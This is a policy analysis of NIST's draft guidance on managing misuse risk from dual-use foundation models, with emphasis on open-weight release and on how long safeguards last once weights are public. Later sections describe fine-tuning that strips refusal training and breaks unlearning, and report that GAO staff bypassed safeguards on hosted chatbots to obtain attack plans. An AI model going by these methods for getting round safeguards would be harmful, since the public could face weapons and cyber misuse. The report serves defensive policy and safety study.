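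SIIA cited Objective 5 as an example, saying that any developer would find it extremely difficult to show that it had adequately managed misuse risk, and that an open developer might find it impossible. Although AISI let each organization choose its own risk tolerance, SIIA expected people to interpret "managing" risk as reducing it to zero.

AISI's text did not support that interpretation, and a lawmaker who copied it would have had to either let each company choose its own risk tolerance, which would make the requirement weak, or set a limit and take responsibility for how strict it was. The worry about Objective 6 is more convincing, because a law that required developers to monitor use and withdraw dangerous models but left out AISI's exceptions would be much harder on open developers.

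SIIA was also concerned about lawsuits. Under Objective 7, developers would publish information about their models' misuse risks, and SIIA thought some might delay or abandon releases to avoid creating evidence against themselves. This concern applied to hosted models too.

Other commenters wanted the guidance to have more force. EPIC asked for strong incentives and accountability measures so that developers would adopt the practices. Titus and Langevin said that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation. SIIA's prediction about the law was therefore reasonable, but people disagreed about whether the outcome it predicted would be a problem.

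### The case for more evidence before publication

MIRI, by contrast, thought developers should respond to uncertainty about models' abilities with greater caution, because evaluations of powerful models were often too unreliable to support a decision. It wanted a company that might be underestimating a model to release it in a way that the company could reverse. For powerful models, MIRI wanted developers to prefer an API to publishing weights, and to have a plan for quickly withdrawing a model that turned out to be unacceptably dangerous.

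MIRI also suggested numerical limits. For example, a company could promise not to deploy a model in a way that created more than a one in 1,000 chance of over 1,000 deaths. MIRI admitted that nobody had a good way to tell whether a model exceeded such a limit, so for the most severe risks it wanted an independent assessment of the developer's argument that the model was safe.

Stanford HAI asked AISI to state that its guidelines should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk." Stanford HAI and MIRI would agree about a model with clear evidence of a large added danger, but not about one whose tests are inconclusive. Under Stanford's wording, the guidelines should not discourage releasing that model openly, while MIRI would have the developer host it instead if it is powerful.

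As a simplified example, suppose that publishing a model's weights, instead of only hosting the model, would bring benefits worth $10 million a year for the three years the model remains useful. Publishing would also have a 5% chance of leading to an attack costing $400 million, an expected loss of $20 million. The expected net benefit of publishing immediately is therefore $30 million − $20 million = $10 million.

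Suppose the company hosts the model safely for a year and learns for certain whether publication would lead to the attack. It would then publish in 95% of cases and collect two years of benefits, for an expected gain of 0.95 × $20 million = $19 million. Waiting is better, even though publishing at once was worthwhile. But if the company learned nothing during the year and published anyway, with the same risk of attack, the expected net benefit would be $20 million − $20 million = 0, and the delay would have cost $10 million.

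So the argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. But MIRI thought evaluations might remain too uncertain to be useful for the foreseeable future. A developer who accepted this as well as MIRI's argument for waiting might never have enough evidence to publish a powerful model. Withholding the model could still be the right decision if the possible harm were large enough, but society would then lose the benefits of openness indefinitely.

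GovAI offered a more specific compromise. Its researchers acknowledged that open models help research, let outsiders examine AI systems and spread control more widely. But they said these models need special care because people can remove the safeguards, nobody can reverse the release, and a developer cannot deny access to particular users, such as terrorists. They asked AISI to tell open developers to consider alternatives to publication, to assess risk more extensively before publishing a highly capable model, and not to publish any model more capable than all existing ones.

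The last request would have been a real restriction on any company that hoped to build the world's best model and publish it. Open developers could still have released a model that matched a closed competitor's once that model existed, perhaps after people had learned something about its dangers. The rule is crude because a model could be the best in the world at translation without being more useful for weapons. A closed model's safety record would also show only part of what people might do with weights they could retrain.

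Titus and Langevin suggested releasing models in stages, with a safety evaluation before each increase in access, rather than a ban of this kind. They praised AISI for being candid about how publishing weights limits a developer's options. They wanted developers to keep the ability to restrict access or return to an earlier version "if possible," a condition that leaves room for open release.

Some of the groups that wanted fuller guidance focused on issues other than open release. In a summary of its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made requests that included more detail on model theft, wider use of red teams and a separate objective for responding to misuse. The Center for AI Policy wanted a roadmap showing when developers should carry out each practice. Neither group's summary called for limits on publishing weights. Their requests would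 have added work for open developers, but the added work before release would have been no greater than for companies that hosted their models.

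## What did the second draft change for open models?

Several commenters had complained that AISI wrote the first draft with hosted models in mind. Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, was disappointed that AISI had treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought." AISI revised the guidance after hearing from more than 70 experts. When NIST announced the second draft in January 2025, it listed "Addressing Open Models" among the main changes. NIST said the revisions would make the guidelines more useful to open developers and help them apply the practices proportionately. It also restated AISI's support for both open and closed models.

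In the second draft, AISI reworded several practices to suit any kind of release, removed some passages about weights, and added a few suggestions for open developers to an appendix of example safeguards. The draft has no section on open models, and its glossary defines neither "open-source" nor "open-weight," although Mozilla had asked for a definition of open-source models.

### Where the wording changed

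The table compares clauses in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft that affected open developers with the corresponding text in the second.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release (Objective 5) | Release weights or otherwise widen access only when misuse risk is "adequately managed" | Base the decision on the available safeguards and how well they work |
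| Options if the risk is too high (5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay it |
| Capability tests (4.1) | Assess what an attacker could achieve with the weights and other tools | Get the best performance possible, for example by fine-tuning the model |
| Monitoring (6.1) | Monitor "where possible," and consider other mechanisms if the weights are widely available | Make a plan that accounts for "differences in deployment strategies" |
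| Examples of responses to misuse (6.2) | Restrict access or strengthen safeguards | Strengthen safeguards or add new ones |
| Publishing weights (Appendix B) | Consider when this is appropriate | Consider offering the model through an API first |
| Withdrawing a model (Appendix B) | An option if the model shows "significant" misuse risk | An option if the risk is "sufficiently extreme" |

### A weaker condition for publishing

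Under the first draft, a developer whose model failed the test in Objective 5 had three choices, and publishing the weights anyway was not one of them. The second draft is less clear, because under Practice 5.3 a developer that cannot adequately manage the risk should "determine whether" to modify or delay the release. A developer could decide to do neither and still follow the wording of the practice.

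The old condition remains in AISI's suggested records. A developer should still document why it concluded that it had adequately managed the risk, including that the risk was within its own tolerance. A company that published weights without reaching that conclusion could not complete this record.

Removing "canceled" has a limited effect on open release, because a company that considers its model too dangerous to publish can host it instead, which counts as modifying the release. The change matters more for a model that is too dangerous even to host. Only delay remains in that case, and AISI does not say how long it should last. AISI softened its advice on stopping development in the same way.

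AISI kept its advice to adjust or halt work on a model that relies on confidentiality if the risk of an intrusion rises. By the same logic, a company that would have to stop work because its model's weights might be stolen should not publish them.

AISI also removed the first draft's endnote on open weights, even though the revision was intended to help open developers. The endnote warned about open weights but acknowledged their advantages, making it one of the few passages that gave developers a reason to publish them. The corresponding notes in the second draft only cite other publications.

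Appendix B kept its warning that publishing weights is practically irreversible.

### Tests without the word "weights"

For capability testing, the second draft mostly changes the wording. AISI no longer tells developers to consider an attacker with the weights, but it asks them to improve the model's performance with fine-tuning, better instructions and additional software, all of which such an attacker could also use. The draft still says red teams should consider every level of access, up to possession of the model's code and parameters.

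In the second draft, AISI newly suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. A company that hosts its model would learn most from testing the finished product, which is what its customers use. The recommendation is especially useful for open models, because people may remove the safeguards once the weights are published, so the company also needs the results without them.

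AISI also stopped asking developers to state how long a red team's results would remain valid. It now asks them to consider how soon they will learn about new ways around the safeguards compared with the public, and whether they could fix the problem quickly. The developer of an open model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so answering these questions would raise its estimate of the risk, though AISI does not say so.

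### Monitoring and responding to misuse

The first draft told open developers to consider other ways of monitoring but did not name any. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute removed that recommendation and suggested some methods elsewhere:

- Appendix B asks developers who make weights available to maintain a feedback mechanism through which they can learn about misuse.
- Practice 6.1 suggests working with content platforms, businesses that adapt the model, cloud companies, researchers and law enforcement to track incidents.
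- The cyber appendix suggests watching forums, news reports and security advisories, however the developer released its model.

These methods are practical, but they detect misuse only after it has left a public trace. A developer might find criminals on a forum recommending its model for writing malware. It would probably not learn about a small group using the model privately, and a security advisory can describe an attack in detail without identifying the model the attackers used. AISI gives the advice about forums and news only in the cyber appendix, although developers could use the same method to look for abusive images or fraud.

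Under the second draft, the developer should still summarize how it monitors each distribution channel. AISI expanded the definition of a channel to include access to a full model on open-source repositories, after Mozilla asked it to name them. The old definition already included the public release of weights, so Mozilla was not quite right to complain that it did not cover open distribution. But the new wording makes it clearer that an open developer's summary should cover the websites that carry its model.

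The new advice on responding to misuse suits open developers better, since they can design stronger safeguards for a later model but cannot restrict access to one they have already released. AISI also changed the aim of Objective 6 from using what developers learn to "adjust deployments" to using it to adapt to new risks and improve future deployments.

However, these edits also apply to hosted models. For a company that hosts its model, restricting access is often the fastest way to stop misuse. The second draft leaves access restrictions to Appendix B and reserves withdrawal for more extreme cases than before. By trying to use the same text for everyone, AISI weakened its advice to the companies that could do more. It could have avoided this by marking which practices applied to which kind of release, as TechFreedom had asked.

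### Trying an API before publishing weights

Appendix B has a new entry called "Release the model in stages." It suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API to understand its effects before they publish the weights. The first draft recommended starting with a limited audience and gradually widening access, but it did not suggest offering an API before publishing weights. MIRI had wanted developers of powerful models to prefer an API, and Titus and Langevin had recommended a safety evaluation before each increase in access. AISI's version is milder than either because it asks developers only to "consider" a trial and does not say what result should prevent publication.

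A trial of this kind can reveal common misuse but is much less informative about rare attacks. Suppose 30,000 people use a hosted model and the developer finds no serious misuse. If one user in 10,000 seriously misused it, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if three million people later run the model on their own machines, a rate just under one in 10,000 would still mean almost 300 cases.

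This calculation also assumes that the developer notices every case and that its API users resemble the people who will download the model. Someone planning a serious attack might wait for the weights because the developer can monitor the API. The trial is still worthwhile if the developer expects frequent problems, such as fraud or abusive images, and has time to fix them before release.

AISI also suggests releasing weaker systems first and watching how people misuse them. An open developer could do this by publishing a small model before a large one. The developer would then learn what people do when they control the weights, which an API trial cannot show, at less risk than if it released the large model first. The evidence would be weaker for abilities that only the large model has.

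### What can hosting platforms control?

Model hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face, are websites where developers post models and datasets for others to find and download. The second draft suggests that these platforms adopt terms of service that reduce misuse risk, and monitor for and report misuse so that the terms can be enforced. It also recommends that developers work with the platforms against "distributions that are intended to increase misuse." An example might be a copy of a model retrained to make sexual images of real people.

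A platform can refuse to carry such a model, remove it or suspend the person who posted it. If it also runs models for its users, it can filter their requests. AISI recommends this kind of safeguard for "distribution platforms," its term for app stores and similar services, when they let people use a model directly. But a platform cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, delete their copies or stop them from posting the model elsewhere.

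Speed is therefore important. If people download a harmful version of a model 500 times a day, a developer that reports it quickly could prevent 10,000 downloads by getting the platform to act on day 10 instead of day 30. The developer could do nothing about the 5,000 copies already downloaded, and anyone who has one could share it again.

The platform also has to recognize which models to remove. This is easy if the person who posted a model advertises it for making abusive images. A model trained to find software flaws is harder to judge, since both criminals and security researchers would want it. In the cyber appendix, AISI acknowledges that criminal use and security research can look the same without more context.

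In its comments on the second draft, CDT suggested that platforms could also help establish norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk, as Hugging Face had already done for how developers describe their models. This would suit open models well, because people who download a model would find the records alongside it. It would also require much less judgment from the platform than deciding which models are dangerous.

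### The appendices on weapons and cyberattacks

AISI's advice on chemical and biological misuse still depends heavily on the developer hosting the model. Appendix D says that basic API restrictions and checks on users can manage many of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated people. Its proposed system for matching access to a model's capabilities also requires the developer to know who its users are. The developer of an open model cannot apply either measure to people who run their own copies.

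Of the four kinds of safeguard the appendix highlights, two depend on control of the servers: blocking misuse and limiting access. Changes to a model's training, such as removing data on viruses and toxins, remain in the weights after publication, but AISI warns that someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model on the missing data. It does not mention that someone could do the same with published weights without stealing them.

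The fourth kind of safeguard works equally well for open and hosted models because it operates outside the model, making an attack harder to carry out. For example, developers could help companies that make DNA screen for suspicious orders, or help laboratories that run experiments for remote customers recognize dangerous requests. AISI added a similar entry to Appendix B that also covers repairing software infrastructure and improving fraud filters. In 2024, Princeton CITP had argued for more work of this kind.

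These protections could be the most useful addition for open developers, but no developer can put them in place alone. Each DNA company decides whom to supply, and an attacker may look for one with weaker checks. AISI warns that severe chemical and biological risks can require highly effective safeguards from the first day of a release. If the outside protections are not ready by then, a developer should not count on them when deciding whether to publish.

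The cyber appendix takes more account of different kinds of release. It explicitly limits account monitoring to models offered through an API and applies its advice on public sources to all models. A developer that planned to publish weights could also use an API trial to give defenders the early access that the appendix recommends, though organizations that are slow to install patches would still be exposed when the trial ended.

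### Which objections did AISI meet?

AISI accepted several of the requests that groups had made about the first draft, answered others with looser wording, and left some alone.

| Request | Who made it | AISI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Assess only the risk a model adds | AI Alliance, TechFreedom, Princeton CITP | Accepted |
| Cover other companies in the supply chain | AI Alliance, Stanford HAI | Added a section on their roles |
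| Name open-source repositories in the glossary | Mozilla | Added them |
| Stop assuming that developers control a released model | AI Alliance, Mozilla | Reworded the main practices, but not the chemical and biological advice |
| Limit the theft objective to proprietary models | AI Alliance | Added "if necessary" and said that relevance depends on how a developer releases the model |
| Reduce the burden on smaller developers | Mozilla, GovAI | Said that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources |
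| Mark which practices apply to open models | TechFreedom | Not adopted |
| List the risks at each level of access | Mozilla | Not adopted |
| Explain the benefits of open models | AI Alliance | Not adopted |
| Advise against publishing a model more capable than all existing ones | GovAI | Not adopted |

Supporters of open models had their clearest success when the second draft adopted the concept of marginal risk. AISI cited NTIA's report on open weights when it introduced the term, which makes it harder to argue that the two agencies' positions were irreconcilable. But AISI left out NTIA's comparison between open and closed models, although SIIA had suggested using marginal risk to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones.

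A developer could still make this comparison by following Practice 5.2, under which it would estimate the risk from each planned release separately. If hosting a model would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack and publishing it would add 0.6, the extra risk from publishing rather than hosting is 0.4 points. A developer needs this difference to weigh the benefits of openness, but AISI does not ask for it.

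AISI added a sentence allowing small developers to do less, but did not specify which practices they could simplify or omit. Mozilla had proposed requirements that varied with a project's size or impact, and GovAI had suggested lighter practices for models trained with less computing power. Without such detail, a careless laboratory could use its size as an excuse to skip the most important tests, and a cautious one might still attempt everything.

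AISI also left the definition of a dual-use foundation model unchanged. Mozilla had asked whether four models with four billion parameters each would count if someone ran them together, and the second draft does not include an answer. Open developers often combine models in this way, and the result can perform well even though each model is small.

In the second draft, AISI replaced a recommendation to weigh a model's benefits when setting risk thresholds with one to consider the costs and benefits of planned mitigations. CDT welcomed "more robust guidance" on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, which seems more positive than the text justifies. An open developer could count the loss of outside research as a cost of keeping its weights private, but AISI does not make that argument. The potential benefits listed in Appendix D come from particular scientific abilities and are unrelated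 to how the developer releases the model.

### Comments on the second draft

The AI Alliance later wrote, in a short introduction to its 2024 comments, that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations." It did not say which ones, but the description is fair for its requests on marginal risk and the supply chain.

Policy groups that commented in March 2025 mostly discussed subjects other than open models. CDT called the new version "a marked improvement" and focused on independent experts, documentation and privacy. Neither CDT nor the Institute for Security and Technology objected in its letter to the treatment of open weights. Neither group develops large models, so their letters are limited evidence of whether open developers were satisfied.

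The Institute for Security and Technology also argued to AISI that companies had commercial reasons to follow the guidelines voluntarily, because good risk management could help them win government contracts, attract investors and recruit staff. These incentives would probably have less effect on a university or volunteer project that gives its model away, so they do not solve the problem of persuading every open developer to take part.

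In the request most relevant to open release, the Center for AI Policy asked for an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness, similar to the scale Mozilla had proposed in 2024. The appendix could have described options between a public API and a public download, such as giving the weights to selected researchers under a contract. This would have given developers more specific advice on how to modify a release that was too risky.

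Biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the most detailed suggestions about safeguards in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). They praised the appendix on chemical and biological misuse but asked how developers would know which safeguards reduced the risk. They proposed adding more groups to uplift studies, so that some participants would use a version of the model with stronger safeguards than others.

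For example, suppose 10% of participants complete a laboratory task without a model, 12% with a model that has safeguards, and 30% with the same model without them. The model adds 20 percentage points without safeguards and two points with them, so the safeguards prevent 90% of the added success. A company that hosts the model could use the 12% figure as long as its safeguards held, but one that publishes the weights would also have to consider the 30% figure.

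The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also worried that the guidance might encourage dangerous experiments. A developer whose tests suggested that its model could help someone make a pathogen might feel pressure to confirm this in a laboratory. AISI had said that organizations typically find it valuable to use safer substitutes, but the center wanted AISI to recommend explicitly against making dangerous, transmissible agents for a test. The center also wanted the guidance to pay more attention to extinct pathogens such as smallpox. People have no natural immunity to them, and instructions already exist, so a general language model might be enough to help an attacker.

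Finally, the center asked AISI to extend the guidelines to the largest biology-specific AI models, which can help design new viruses or toxins. Because these tools are often hard for non-experts to use, the center wanted developers of general models to test whether a chatbot could guide someone through using one. This matters for open release because someone who downloads both models could combine them privately, without either developer seeing the result.

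## Do safeguards last once weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the protections built into the model remain in every copy. In Appendix B of the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests four such protections, all of which depend on how the developer trains the model. It warns that mitigations vary widely in effectiveness, but does not say how long any of the four would last if other people trained the model further.

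In experiments from 2025 and 2026, refusal training and unlearning usually failed after a small amount of further training. The effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data generally lasted longer, but people with suitable data could still teach a model much of what had been filtered out.

### How the four measures are meant to work

- Data filtering removes dangerous examples before training, so that the model never learns from them. AISI's examples are biological sequence data and known images of sexual abuse.
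- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model usually still has the knowledge it declines to share.
- Modification-resistant training tries to make the finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. AISI cites *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2022 paper by Henderson and colleagues, whose subtitle promises only to increase "the costs of harmful dual uses."
- Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. One common method, representation misdirection, scrambles the model's internal response to text on a chosen subject while leaving its response to other text alone.

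How well a safeguard lasts in an open-weight model depends mainly on what an attacker has to restore. An attacker can undo refusal training just by changing the model's behavior. Unlearning may leave some of the knowledge in a form that further training can recover. If the developer filtered the knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to supply it, which takes computing power and suitable text.

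Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how much further training a model needs before it performs like an unprotected one. They measure this training in steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly, or in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Many use a harmless subject, such as ordinary medicine, in place of a dangerous one.

### Refusal training and unlearning

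Refusal training offers little protection against someone who has the weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities, as measured by benchmarks. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version with further training in biology and web browsing scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

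Only one person has to remove a model's refusal training, because others can download the modified version. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models. Refusal training may still deter casual misuse of the original model, but a developer estimating the risk of a serious attack should assume that the attacker has a copy that does not refuse.

Unlearning is more ambitious because it targets the knowledge itself. However, Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Methods designed to resist modification have lasted somewhat longer, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best such unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial training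 when other researchers tested them.

The methods are difficult to rank. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in this field because researchers choose different attacks, make different assumptions about attackers and measure success differently. It offers a shared set of tests to make results comparable. Without shared tests, a developer could truthfully report that a safeguard survived every attack the developer tried, and still know little about how it compares with others.

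### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on all of the data and others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

To filter the training data, a simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then classified each flagged document as a concern or not. The strictest version of the filter skipped the language model and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Even with both steps, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

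The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a second version in which the models could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

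They then trained the models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added afterward. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

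O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good data would be harder for an attacker. The relatively harmless test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material might take much more expertise to assemble. But they did not establish how much dangerous material an attacker would need, and an attacker can collect any papers a developer filtered out if anyone can read them in a journal.

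### Do newer experiments support filtering?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to keep the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, from learning medicine without damaging their knowledge of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing power.

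The more precise filter was also harder to undo. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many training tokens after this filtering as after unlearning to bring their largest models back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text. After document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as many as after unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found over their own baselines.

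Rathi and Radford also found that filtering doesn't have to interfere with refusal training. After refusal training, the model with the more precise filter refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. A model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but should check that the combination works.

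Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added another measure, which they call suppression. While training their models on filtered text, they periodically trained the models to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
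|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the amount of text needed by a factor of about 20. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, or roughly the length of 15 to 20 books. An attacker with the right material could easily train on that much text. However, the model had not fully recovered at that point, and even after a longer attack it did worse on medical questions than a model with document filtering alone.

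These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies are hard to compare. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models with much less training, and their attack only had to match an unfiltered model that probably had little medical knowledge. Their results are more useful for comparing how long the methods last than for estimating how long a method would last in a large commercial model.

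*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) retested models from *Deep Ignorance* and argues that removing information from the training data does not by itself guarantee that a model will resist later training. A developer would have to test the finished model to find out whether it does.

### Filtering biological sequences

Two studies are directly relevant to AISI's suggestion to filter biological sequence data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models did worse on tasks involving viral proteins but not on other tasks, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance, although this took more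 computing power for larger models.

The other study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Evo 2's developers had deliberately left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but the study found that the model still contained information related to how virulent a virus is.

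AISI had anticipated both problems in the second draft, warning that models could be retrained on excluded data and may apply what they learn in one area of biology to another. The experiments suggest that filtering sequences is worth doing but is weak protection on its own, especially since many viral sequences are public.

### What filtering cannot keep out

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage containing the answer. The models did well, despite having little of this knowledge. People who run a model privately can give it documents or connect it to a search engine, so filtering its training data does not stop it from explaining or combining dangerous information from those sources.

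Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Models with it often failed to answer even when given the passage, and combining it with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks. But every combination failed when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the relevant passages.

How serious this is depends on how much risk the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model might not help much. That is less reassuring if the attacker needs the model to interpret the search results.

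Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of misuse than others. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering would do little against harassment or simple fraud, which require no rare knowledge.

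Filtering training data to prevent cyber misuse may be difficult for a different reason. AISI notes that most cyber capabilities have both offensive and defensive uses, so removing material about software flaws could make a model worse at fixing them. The filtering experiments described here covered medicine and biology, so they provide no direct evidence about cyber skills or about AISI's other example, removing known abusive images.

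Another difficulty is deciding what to remove. A filter can miss relevant documents, which the model then learns from, or remove so much that the model loses useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that tries to confine unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training, so the developer can remove it afterward. Methods of this kind can tolerate more labeling mistakes than filtering can. An earlier one worked even when researchers had labeled only half of the harmful examples.

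None of the filtered models in these experiments was large enough to count as a dual-use foundation model under the drafts' definition. Effects that grow with model size are encouraging, but larger models are also better at using information in a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the real-world effectiveness of open-weight safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

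OpenAI filtered the training data of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, but less thoroughly. It reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After similar training to stop refusing requests, the two models performed about equally well on biology. Halving some of the data apparently made little difference. This is consistent with the stronger results from removing nearly all of it.

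The study's main purpose was to find out what a capable attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI said in its model card that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify an open model. AISI recommends something similar in the second draft, as the table shows.

| AISI's advice | What OpenAI did | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Get the best performance possible from the model (4.1) | Trained it further with the company's most effective methods and gave it tools | Whether more elaborate tools or more biology data would have helped |
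| Account for attackers who have more resources than the testers (4.1) | Assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing | What attackers could do with methods invented later |
| Test with and without safeguards (4.2) | Compared the original model with versions that no longer refused | How much protection refusals give against less skilled people |
| Compare the model with others already in use (1.3 and 4.1) | Tested other open-weight models and the hosted model o3 | How dangerous the other open models would be after similar training |

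SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before two other strong open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out, so the comparison may overstate gpt-oss's advantage at release.

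The extra training made little difference to cyber skills. OpenAI used 264 hacking challenges for this training, but the improvement on harder, professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had not refused these cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

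OpenAI released the model although its refusals would not last, partly because it judged that even the modified version added little risk. This is a sound way to use AISI's advice, but only while the model stays below the developer's risk threshold with its safeguards removed. If a future model exceeded that threshold, the developer would need a more durable safeguard or a different way to release it.

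That situation may come soon. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" capability level, and called for stronger defenses in society and better ways to prevent harmful retraining. According to *TamperBench*, developers of leading closed models have since warned that their models may be reaching dangerous thresholds, and the best open-weight models are only several months behind.

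Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO, the US congressional watchdog, reports that its staff bypassed safeguards on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and obtained a feasible attack plan from each in less than 12 hours. Unlike developers of open-weight models, these companies can then strengthen the safeguards for all their users.

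## What happened to the guidance after the institute was reorganized?

As of December 2026, NIST has not published a final version of NIST AI 800-1, and the second draft, from January 2025, is still the latest. NIST has not withdrawn the draft, given it a new number or explained why the work stopped. Since the draft came out, President Trump has revoked the order that called for the guidance, and the institute that wrote it has changed its name twice.

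### The order behind the guidance

Trump took office on January 20, 2025, five days after AISI published the second draft. That day he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110 from 2023. The U.S. Code now contains only a short note on that order's subject and revocation.

The revocation ended NIST's instruction to write the guidelines but left the draft in place, because documents that agencies write under an order remain until someone rescinds them. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It also required senior White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so.

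AI 800-1 could have passed or failed such a review. The new policy's stated purposes included national security, a main concern of the draft, and economic competitiveness, which several commenters thought the guidance would harm. NIST never announced any decision about AI 800-1 resulting from the review.

Meanwhile, the consultation continued. The formal notice, FR Tracker's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, asked for comments "pursuant to" the 2023 order, which was revoked days later. But NIST updated its announcement of the second draft on February 4, two weeks after the revocation, and still invited comments until March 15. The Institute for Security and Technology sent its letter on March 14, and other groups also wrote that month, although NIST no longer had an order to finish the work.

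### Which legal bases survived?

A president can revoke an executive order without Congress but cannot repeal a statute that way, so the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the drafts cite, remained in force. Congress passed it as part of a defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. The Act created a national AI program and added section 278h-1 to title 15 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI and develop a voluntary framework for managing its risks. NIST could also rely on the older statute that sets out its general functions. It had cited that statute when it asked for comments on the first draft.

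These laws give NIST enough authority to finish AI 800-1, but neither requires a document about misuse or sets a deadline for one. The revocation therefore made a required task optional.

Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the October 2024 national security memorandum, which was a separate instruction. But when the memorandum's deadline passed on April 22, 2025, AISI had published the guidance only as a draft, so federal agencies had no final text of the part on biological and chemical safety that they were supposed to adopt.

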